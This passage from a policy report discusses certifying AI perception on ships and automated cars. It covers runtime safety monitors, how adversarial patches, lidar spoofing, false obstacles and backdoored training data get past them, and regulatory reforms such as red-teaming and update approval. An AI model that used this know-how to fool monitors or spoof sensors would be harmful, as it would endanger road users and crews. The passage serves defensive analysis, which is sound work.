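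The saving holds only if the staged commands resemble the ones the learned system really gives, which retraining can change. Suppose a system gives 100 dangerous commands in some period and the monitor stops 99. After retraining, the system gives only ten in the same period, but they are subtler and the monitor stops seven. The car now has three dangerous failures instead of one, even though the learned system has become safer. A certificate for the monitor therefore can't simply carry over to every new version of the learned system, even if the monitor's code hasn't changed.

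### A monitor that shares the error

Some monitors check the planned path against the learned detector's list of objects. This can catch a planner that steers into a listed pedestrian, but if an adversarial patch keeps the detector from listing the pedestrian, the monitor will approve the path.

Perception Simplex avoids this by processing the lidar data separately, so a patch that deceives only the camera should not affect it. A laser aimed at the lidar still could. In the driving test by Sato and colleagues, the software that drove into the mock car also grouped lidar points by a conventional method. A verified algorithm is guaranteed to be correct only for the data it receives, so if the laser has removed a pedestrian from those data, the algorithm can work as verified and still report an empty road.

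In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) examine when a monitor can safely use information from the learned system. They want the monitor to know where the lanes are, so that it doesn't brake for an object in the next lane. Their proof allows the monitor to use a learned function that neither feeds into the detector it supervises nor depends on that detector. The monitor must not use anything that feeds into the detector, such as a shared stage that prepares the sensor data, because one fault there could mislead both.

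The team tested this in simulation by making the learned system miss a stationary obstacle. They ran each combination of design and obstacle position ten times.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

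The lane information helped a great deal, but the experiment assumed it was correct. One neural network produced both the lane and obstacle estimates from the same camera and lidar. Neither estimate feeds into the other, so the arrangement meets the proof's definition of independence. But glare or an adversarial patch could still corrupt both at once, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The proof also gives a formula for the chance of failure when both estimates are wrong:

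P = f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁)

Here f₁ is the chance that the lane error causes a failure by itself, f₂ is the chance that an unhandled missed obstacle causes one, and f₃ is the chance that the lane error misleads the monitor. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but whether it is depends on these probabilities, which they did not measure. If f₁ is 0.1, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, using the lane information raises the chance of failure from 10 to about 50 percent, compared with 91 percent without a monitor.

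### Braking for nothing

In nine of the ten runs near the lane, Perception Simplex stopped a car that was in no danger. On a real road, these stops could have caused rear-end collisions.

Even a very low rate of false alarms can cause frequent needless braking across a fleet. If a monitor checks ten lidar scans a second and one check in a million sets off a false alarm, the car brakes hard needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, this would happen about 360 times a day.

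The monitor could wait until three scans in a row show the obstacle, which would add 0.2 seconds to the delay. In the dry-road example, this would lower the maximum safe speed from about 55 to 51 km/h, which seems acceptable. Voting between sensors is another option. Werling and colleagues note that if a car brakes when two of its three sensors agree, an error in one sensor will not make it miss a pedestrian or stop unnecessarily.

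Gentler responses than braking also help. With lane information, the monitor could often release the accelerator instead. In a separate simulation, the monitor passed the obstacle's position to a planner that could choose a new path, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes. Replanning works only if the planner reacts before the last safe moment to brake.

Waiting for more scans reduces random false alarms but does little against an attacker, who can keep a false object in place. In another test by Sato and colleagues, a false wall of lidar points made the vehicle stop. A monitor that must brake for every solid object in its path would also brake for that wall, which would give an attacker a dependable way to stop cars. At sea, a false target could make a ship turn or stop in a traffic lane. If the design requires a person to restart each vehicle, one attacker could block a road with robotaxis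 while they waited for remote staff to restart them. An assessor should test the monitor with false obstacles as well as hidden ones, and record what happens to the traffic behind the vehicle.

### Protecting the monitor from intruders

An independent monitor doesn't help if someone can break into the learned system's computer and change the monitor too. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a small rover that keeps the learned system and the monitor separate. A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual ones, isolated the neural network and its internet connection from the monitor, and only the monitor controlled the lidar and the motors. The monitor lowered the speed limit as the rover approached walls and stopped it if it got too close.

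When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within 0.1 seconds. They then simulated a cyberattack by doubling the network's speed commands, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor without hitting anything. But they describe only one such run and concede that it may not count as a proper cyberattack.

The monitor was also less independent than it looked. The team had kept the side zones narrow to avoid false stops in the two-metre-wide corridor, and considered this safe because the network could command at most one metre per second. The simulated intruder removed that limit. A monitor should enforce such a limit itself, like the simple steering limit that Werling and colleagues described for lane-keeping systems.

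iTrust's *Guidelines for Cyber Risk Management in Autonomous Shipping* consider intruders on a whole ship. iTrust is a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, not a regulator, and its advice binds nobody. iTrust (2023) concentrates on ships with no crew that people control from shore, and covers the shore control centre, the communication links, the ship's controller for engines and cargo, and the navigation system. It warns that the shore centre opens a route for hackers, and that attackers could blind the navigation system or feed it false information.

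The guidelines also note that such ships can't judge their own competence or hand control back when the automation falters, so operators have to watch for problems. This is a good argument for a runtime monitor. However, iTrust's summary mostly recommends general measures: several layers of protection, security from the design stage, staff training and backups for some critical systems. iTrust recognises that some AI models on board are open to adversarial attack, but proposes no specific test for them in the summary. The guidelines are more useful for protecting the computers around a learned component than for judging the component itself.

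E26 already requires new ships to separate their networks, which keeps an intruder in one system from reaching the others. Digital signatures can protect the learned component's files if the developer signs each approved version and the ship loads only files with a valid signature. This stops someone from swapping the model during an update, but not from poisoning the training data beforehand. A developer unaware of a backdoor like the Plymouth team's would still sign the model containing it.

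The link to shore needs encryption and proof of identity at both ends, but neither prevents jamming. On Bauza, the AI module took over when the link dropped, so anyone able to jam the signal could choose when the module was in charge. A crewless ship should therefore have a fallback that is safe without help from shore, and its assessor should test the loss of the link together with attacks on the sensors.

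Commands from shore should also go through the monitor, since an intruder in the control centre could otherwise run the ship aground. But if the operator can never overrule the monitor, they can't move a ship that has stopped for a falsely detected obstacle. The monitor could let the operator proceed at very low speed. This would work well for a car, but a large ship in a strong current may need more speed for its rudder to have any effect.

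## Proposals to revise the standards

Equipment approval is probably the easiest place to add requirements for AI at sea, because the notified bodies and test procedures already exist. The European Commission drafted a proposal to do this, on behalf of all 27 EU countries, for the May 2026 session of the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee. It did so because there were no agreed criteria for approving equipment such as AI radars. It also predicted that the draft MASS Code would not give assessors enough to judge the AI in navigation equipment. That prediction was fair, since the adopted Code does not require the evidence they would need.

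### A performance standard for AI on the bridge

The Commission proposed a recommendation on performance standards for AI embedded in navigational and communication equipment. The standards would cover bridge and radio equipment that SOLAS requires, such as radar, electronic charts, AIS and distress radios, but only where the AI performs a safety function. Radar that uses AI to label echoes would be covered, because a wrong label could contribute to a collision. The Commission's examples also include integrated navigation systems with AI decision support. The same collision avoidance program might therefore have to meet the standards when built into such a system but not when sold separately.

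The Commission listed five topics for the standards, which closely follow the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act.

| Topic | What the standards should ensure | Matching articles of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A structured process for managing the AI's risks | 9 |
| Data quality and governance | Suitable, reliable data under controlled management | 10 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reliable performance in foreseeable conditions, and resilience to errors and malicious interference | 15 |
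| Human oversight and transparency | Operators who can understand, monitor and override the system | 13 and 14 |
| Traceability and documentation | Records from which an assessor can reconstruct key events | 11 and 12 |

The five topics on the list cover both learned behaviour and deception, but the draft does not specify an error rate, an attack to test against or a minimum number of test images. The Commission left the detailed requirements to IMO working groups, and a notified body could make little use of the topics until those groups had turned them into tests.

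Although it is called a recommendation, the proposal would set a minimum for type approval, because SOLAS requires navigation equipment to meet performance standards at least as strict as those the IMO has adopted. The Commission planned to use this route, which needs no new treaty text.

The Commission expects no significant extra cost for the industry, because nobody would have to buy new equipment and manufacturers would be the ones to show that their equipment complies. Manufacturers would presumably raise prices to cover some of that work. In a checklist attached to the draft, the Commission also answers "yes" when asked whether the change could compromise or delay certification, and explains that authorities may have more criteria to check. A real test is worth that delay, but the shortage of assessors who understand machine learning would lengthen it.

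Under the proposed timetable, the IMO's sub-committee on navigation would agree on the structure in 2027 and finish the draft in 2028. The Maritime Safety Committee would then approve it.

### The committee's answer

In May the committee discussed a related paper from Austria and other countries on AI in marine equipment generally. The International Maritime Rescue Federation told its members in its *IMO Briefing Paper* that the discussions could affect detection equipment on rescue vessels and aircraft, and systems in rescue centres ashore.

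The committee took note of the paper but approved no new work, according to IMO's report of the session. One view was that the issue was important but that a formal proposal at the next session would be premature. Another was that any new work should also cover AI used by companies ashore and the concerns of coastal and port states. The committee invited interested countries to join the sponsors in proposing a "non-mandatory instrument" on AI in safety-critical equipment at a future session.

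That wording is broader than the Commission's draft, since safety-critical equipment could include a separate collision-avoidance program or AI that controls an engine. It may also be weaker, because a non-mandatory instrument could be a set of guidelines, which would not become a minimum for type approval as a performance standard would.

The committee next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026. If it does not approve the work until its following session, in June 2027, and the sub-committee still needs two annual sessions, the standards are unlikely to be ready before 2029.

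The IMO could first adopt a short standard on data and testing, then add tests for specific attacks later. AI equipment is already on sale, and some requirements would not go out of date. Separating training data from test data, for example, makes sense for any learned component. The advantage of waiting is that a test written too early could suit today's sensors but be useless for the next generation.

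### The road to a mandatory MASS Code

The IMO plans to make the voluntary MASS Code mandatory through a new chapter of SOLAS. Under the road map annexed to the IMO's session report, the chapter would enter into force on 1 January 2032. SOLAS amendments normally take effect only once every four years, and countries must adopt them at least 18 months beforehand, so the deadline for adoption is 1 July 2030.

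Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036, the next date in the cycle. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept it. The road map includes an assessment of whether the mandatory Code is mature enough, with the option of changing the date. Missing the deadline by a few months could delay the Code by four years, which pressures negotiators to leave out difficult subjects. A test for false targets could easily be left out unless somebody has tried it by then.

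An experience-building phase is supposed to supply that kind of evidence. Countries will report how ships operate under the voluntary Code, and the IMO will analyse the reports while it drafts the mandatory text. The committee agreed to the phase in May, but the working group ran out of time to design it. At the December session, a new group is due to write the reporting template and the specifications for a shared database.

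Countries disagree about how much data to collect. South Korea proposed a three-stage process, modelled on the IMO's experience with ballast water rules. Japan suggested a standard feedback form with three categories. One Sea, an industry association for autonomous shipping, wants standardised data collection and strict deadlines. Some delegations worried about the burden on developing countries.

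The reporting burden is a reasonable concern, but a short form with the right fields would be more useful than a long one without them. To learn anything about AI, the IMO needs at least the hours of operation, the software version, the number of times people took over, and any contact that only one sensor reported. The hours are needed to calculate a failure rate, and the version is needed to tell whether a failure came before or after retraining.

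Even good reports will support only modest conclusions, because few autonomous ships exist. If 20 ships each ran their systems for 5,000 hours a year over three years with no serious failure, they would accumulate 300,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, the rate of serious failures could still be as high as one in 100,000 hours, or one per ship every 20 years. Every retraining also weakens the evidence. The phase will therefore be more useful for finding problems than for proving safety, and countries should use it to run planned trials with false targets rather than wait for data from real attacks.

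In the negotiations over the certificates, the classification societies also asked for records that use the version number to show when software needs renewed verification or a survey (IACS, *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6*, 2026). Countries could add the missing version field during the review without reopening the rest of the Code. A surveyor would then at least notice if the network on board differed from the one that passed.

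Separate IMO work could reduce the differences between flag states. Many mandatory rules leave a matter "to the satisfaction of the Administration", meaning that the flag state decides. The committee agreed to advance work on guidelines for such provisions, starting with a list of them. This work will not cover the MASS Code while the code is voluntary, but it could cover the mandatory version. The plan for testing a ship's response to incorrect inputs would be a good candidate for such guidelines.

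### A code for cyber risk at sea

The IMO has also begun work on a non-mandatory Maritime Cyber Code, with a target date of 2028. Its Facilitation Committee, which deals with port formalities and digital data, started the project. The Maritime Safety Committee joined in May and approved the road map. A joint expert group plans to meet in 2027 if the IMO's Council approves.

The drafters could follow IACS's requirements E26 and E27, which already apply to the builders of most new ships. Copying them would help older ships and ships outside the main classification societies, but would not require tests with false AIS messages.

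The drafters could close the gap by defining interference to include false signals and altered objects that a ship's sensors detect. Shipowners would then have to consider them in every cyber risk assessment, whether or not the ship used AI. This would be better than a rule for learned components alone, because false satellite positions also mislead conventional autopilots. The main drawback is that cybersecurity staff know computer networks better than radar or neural networks, so the code would need to specify who carries out the sensor tests.

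### How the EU AI Act reaches ships and vehicles

The AI Act is one of the few binding laws that cover both poisoned training data and adversarial inputs. Article 10 requires suitable data for training and testing high-risk systems. Article 15 requires robustness and, where appropriate, measures against both risks. An AI safety component is high-risk if it is part of a listed type of product that needs third-party assessment, so an AI radar would be high-risk.

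However, Article 2(2) exempts products with their own EU approval laws, including marine equipment and road vehicles, from almost all of the Act. So a radar maker or carmaker does not have to meet Articles 10 and 15 directly, but the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for those products. Article 105 creates this duty for marine equipment, Article 107 for general vehicle approval, and Article 109 for the vehicle safety regulation under which the Commission wrote its rules on fully automated vehicles.

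The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the timing and some details of the AI Act. Articles 102 to 110 have applied since 27 July 2026, so the Commission must already take account of the high-risk requirements. Those requirements will not apply to other regulated products until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. They do not yet bind any manufacturer, and the technical standards for them are late.

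The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component. AI used only for convenience or to optimise performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the high-risk label by calling a radar classifier a convenience feature if a misclassification could cause a collision.

The effect of the indirect route depends on how the Commission interprets the words "take into account". It could copy the requirement on adversarial inputs into the marine equipment list, or consider the requirement and decide that existing tests are enough. It has no deadline. Its duty for industrial machinery is stronger. The European Union moved machinery to the same group of products as ships and cars, but ordered the Commission to write AI requirements that reflect the high-risk rules and apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must also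 reflect the Act's articles on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, none of which the duty for ships and cars covers.

A type-approved car's brakes and crash protection already go through far more checks than most machines do, and a carmaker or shipowner could cite this to justify the lighter treatment. It is a poor reason to leave out adversarial inputs, because neither sector clearly tests for them.

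For ships, the first opportunity will be the next revision of the EU equipment list, which the Commission has recently replaced every year. But the marine equipment directive mostly relies on IMO standards, and the Commission can write its own technical specifications only in exceptional circumstances, which is why it took its proposal to the IMO first. If the IMO keeps postponing the work, the Commission will have to either accept a weaker list or argue that unassessed AI is a serious enough threat to justify EU tests. Even then, the directive would not cover a separate collision-avoidance program until a mandatory MASS Code changed that.

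The route for cars is more direct, because the Commission can amend its rules on fully automated vehicles itself. It could, for example, require manufacturers to report how their cars respond to altered road signs. A manufacturer that obtains approval under UN Regulation No. 185 might not face the same requirement, since Articles 107 and 109 bind the Commission but not the UN forum.

The amendments added Article 60a, which lets EU countries permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in these products but does not require them to. The tests check whether the AI complies with Articles 8 to 15. The company and the authority must agree on a test plan, and the country must notify the Commission of its testing framework. A port state could use the article to run supervised tests of a ferry or cargo ship with false AIS messages.

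### Standards in preparation at ISO and IEC

ISO is working on a third edition of ISO 26262. The current edition dates from 2018, before ISO published its present standards on the safety of the intended functionality and on AI in vehicles. A new edition could clarify how these standards relate and specify who must derive the detector's target from the target for the whole car.

A revision could also change how engineers rate controllability, which depends on what the driver and people nearby can do to avoid harm. If nobody can react in time, a robotaxi gets the worst rating, C3, whether it can reach the hard shoulder after a fault or only stop in its lane. A 2026 proposal would extend the concept to suit automated vehicles.

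Extending the controllability rating to cover a car's automatic fallback would again separate good designs from bad ones, but it could also let a manufacturer count the same protection twice. Under ISO 26262, engineers must rate each hazard as if the car had no safety mechanisms. A hazard with the highest severity and exposure ratings requires ASIL D if it is rated C3, but only ASIL B if the fallback lowers that rating to C1. The manufacturer could then develop the fallback itself less rigorously, even though the lower rating depended on it.

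One solution is to give credit for a fallback only if the company develops it to the original level. ISO 26262 already has a similar procedure, called decomposition, in which two independent elements share a strict requirement. Neither method protects against an attacker who can both cause the fault and disable the fallback, so the company would still need the kind of joint safety and security analysis that Pavlitska and colleagues propose.

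ISO and IEC have been turning ISO/IEC TR 5469, their technical report on AI and functional safety, into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The specification has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. An assessor can check a manufacturer's work against the requirements, whereas the report only describes methods.

The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II can't fully meet them, but engineers can identify other methods that give it the properties it needs. For Class III, nobody knows of such methods. A camera detector would usually belong in Class II at best, so its certification depends on which methods the specification accepts. The report also has a usage level, C, for AI that is outside the safety function but can increase the demand on that function. An example is a learned controller under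 an independent monitor, because the monitor must stop each bad command the controller gives.

This classification could help ships as well as cars because it is not tied to one industry. The IMO could also cite it instead of writing everything itself. The report treats resilience to adversarial inputs as a property to consider, which requires less evidence than passing a test.

### Five reforms compared

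Regulators could close the remaining gaps in several ways. The table shows what each reform would contribute and which planned text could include it.

| Reform | Use against faults in learned behaviour | Use against deception | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed robustness tests | Finds known weaknesses, such as poor detection in fog | Finds weakness to known attacks | IMO performance standard, EU equipment list |
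| Mandatory red-teaming | Limited | Finds attacks the manufacturer overlooked | Maritime Cyber Code, guidance for R155 |
| Required monitors | Limits the harm from bad commands | Good only if the attack does not affect the monitor's sensors | Mandatory MASS Code, ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| Approval of model updates | Finds skills lost in retraining | Good only if the tests include attacks | MASS certificate records, UN rules on updates |
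| Incident reporting | Finds faults that testers missed | Finds only attacks that somebody notices | Experience-building phase, national rules |

Fixed tests hold every manufacturer to the same standard, but developers can train for them. If an authority always uses the same ten patches, a company can add those patches to its training images and pass with a detector that fails on a different one. The tests can also become outdated before the rules are revised. Attacks on traffic-sign recognition improved considerably within about a year, whereas a rule change at the IMO takes several years.

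A partial remedy is to specify the attacker's abilities and the pass mark in the rule, but keep the actual test scenes secret and replace them regularly. Replacement is necessary because companies would learn the scenes through repeated examinations. If an authority drew 30 scenes at random from a pool of 200 for each examination, a company that applied five times and learned the scenes each time would have seen about 56 percent of the pool. The authority would need to add new scenes faster than companies learned the old ones. Even a test whose scenes were already known would have some value, since any test with a simple patch could have shown that the AI module on Bauza had no defences.

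Red teams design their attacks for the system they are testing instead of working from a fixed list. This costs far more and requires people who understand neural networks, radio equipment and either ships or cars, and such people are scarce. A weak team may also find nothing, and its report would then look to the manufacturer like evidence of safety.

The effort is more reasonable when spread over a product line. If five people spend ten weeks on a collision-avoidance system that goes into 100 ships, that is half a person-week per ship. Developers of one-off vessels would need a cheaper option, such as a shared team financed by several classification societies. To guard against weak teams, a regulator could require a minimum effort, full access to the model and a list of attack types to try. It could also appoint the team, so that manufacturers can't pick an undemanding one. If the team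 found no successful attacks, its report would show what a competent attacker with known resources had failed to do, though it would not give a failure rate.

IRClass (2026), the Indian classification society, supports this kind of independent scrutiny. It argues that AI that affects safety should be governed with the same discipline as other safety-critical systems, and points out that shipping has long accepted outside checks on hull structures, propulsion and fire protection. Classification societies earn money from such checks, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the comparison is sound.

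Mandatory monitors would reduce the testing that the learned component itself needs. But a rule could force a poor monitor onto systems that work better without one. Perception Simplex, for example, often stopped a simulated car that was in no danger. To avoid this, a regulator could set limits for both missed dangers and false alarms and leave the design open. If no monitor can meet both limits on a given ship, the flag state could restrict the ship's speed or waters until one can.

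A person on the bridge or ashore can also serve as a kind of monitor if the system gives them useful information. IRClass argues that a risk score alone is of little use to an officer, who needs to know which data produced the warning and how uncertain those data are. A very simple explanation may be enough to reveal deception. An operator who reads that a tanker appears on AIS but not on radar or camera has good reason to question the turn towards the shoal, even without knowing anything about the network's weights.

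Requiring approval of model updates is the most direct response to Waymo's August 2025 release, which disrupted how its cars behaved around school buses. It also has the most obvious drawback, because approval would also delay the fix. If a fault caused one dangerous event every 500,000 miles, a fleet driving two million miles a week would have 16 more during a four-week review. Bureau Veritas (2025) considers continuous monitoring and adjustment necessary for machine learning, so updates might also be too frequent for assessors to keep up.

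Regulators could reduce the delay by letting companies install urgent fixes as soon as they pass the standard driving or sailing tests, and reviewing the full evidence afterwards. Routine updates would still wait for the review. Companies might label routine updates as urgent, so the authority would need the power to make them restore the previous version. Reverting helps only if the previous version is safer, and in some cases both versions will have serious faults. The fleet would then have to stop or operate within narrower limits, as Waymo's did when it restricted freeway driving.

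Incident reporting is relatively inexpensive and reveals problems that nobody thought to test for. Its main weakness is that unnoticed attacks go unreported. Companies also have a legal incentive to report as little as possible, particularly if the reports may be used in court.

Automatic reports would help with both problems. A ship could record every case in which AIS, radar and cameras disagreed for more than a set time, together with the raw sensor data, even if nothing happened afterwards. Most of these records would concern radar clutter or small boats without AIS, so somebody would have to check a sample. Regulators would learn how often false ships appear and where, and could share confirmed attacks with test laboratories without naming the company. A laboratory that received the false positions from the Black Sea in 2017, for instance, could have tested receivers against them within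 weeks.
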